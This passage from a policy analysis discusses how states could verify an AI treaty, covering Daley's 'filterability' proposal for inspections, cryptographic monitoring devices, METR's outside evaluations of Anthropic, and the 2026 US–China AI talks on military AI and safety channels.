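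Daley's remedy is "filterability", which extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from single instruments to a whole monitoring system. Daley argues that designers should separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley also wants governments, companies and scientists to test the equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed, measuring how well it detects violations and how much other information it reveals. They would agree in advance on which methods of cheating to test, so that opponents could not keep inventing new ones. Daley expects these steps to slow the loop but not stop it.

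Optimists think that technology can let states verify more while intruding less. Cankaya and colleagues' network device, for example, sends the inspecting side only hashes. Harack and colleagues argue that cryptography already supports verification across the internet, and that similar methods could check computing on a very large scale while protecting everyone's secrets. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, though many of these solutions have not been built.

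The optimists have the better argument about individual instruments. A well-designed device can stop the loop at its first step, since a state has less reason to withhold data that reveal only compliance. Daley's argument is stronger for a whole system, which would also need guards, site visits and interviews, whose findings are harder to filter. The history of arms control also suggests that the loop tends to occur but is not inevitable. As seismographs improved, critics of a nuclear test ban shifted their objections to smaller and smaller explosions. But when the Soviet Union objected to what CargoScan might record, experts from both sides settled the matter in five days.

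Daley adds that monitoring must be fast. If inspectors discover a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the other side learns of the run but gets no warning. Rerunning records is too slow to give that warning unless it happens during the run.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Some companies already let outsiders examine their AI systems on a small scale. The non-profit METR has tested models made by the American AI company Anthropic and reviewed the company's reporting on their risks.

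This work is a useful practical precedent for any future inspectorate. It can show what outsiders need to see to judge a company's claims, and whether they can publish their findings without giving away secrets.

Anthropic's work with METR is much less informative about inspection by a rival state. METR has no army or competing AI programme that could use what its staff learn, so working with it does not weaken Anthropic in a conflict. Chinese inspectors would report to a government that might copy the models or sabotage the data centres. Anthropic could presumably also stop working with METR, whereas a treaty would have to work even when the host regretted signing it.

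### American–Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI again, but not about inspections. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, two years after the last one. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua University, called the decision significant and the gap remarkable. At a summit in September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

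Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims of the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents. A government can do most of this without letting anyone inspect its data centres.

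The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that, after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

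The one rule that the two leaders are reported to have agreed on is among the hardest to check. Inspectors cannot tell by counting chips whether an officer or a program ordered an attack, and the evidence would be inside command posts and weapons. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term. Daley's bargain works only if neither side expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance, and the second remark suggests that Trump does. VOA also reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting,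 Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

On 3 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Their armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing had announced after the September summit.

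Joint technical testing, which Daley recommends, could begin before any agreement on limits, but few people are available to do it. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in California where about 40 people largely agreed on a basic design, which would add monitoring devices to existing data centres and use a secure facility to check the results. The participants found almost no one in mainland China working on how to verify an AI treaty.
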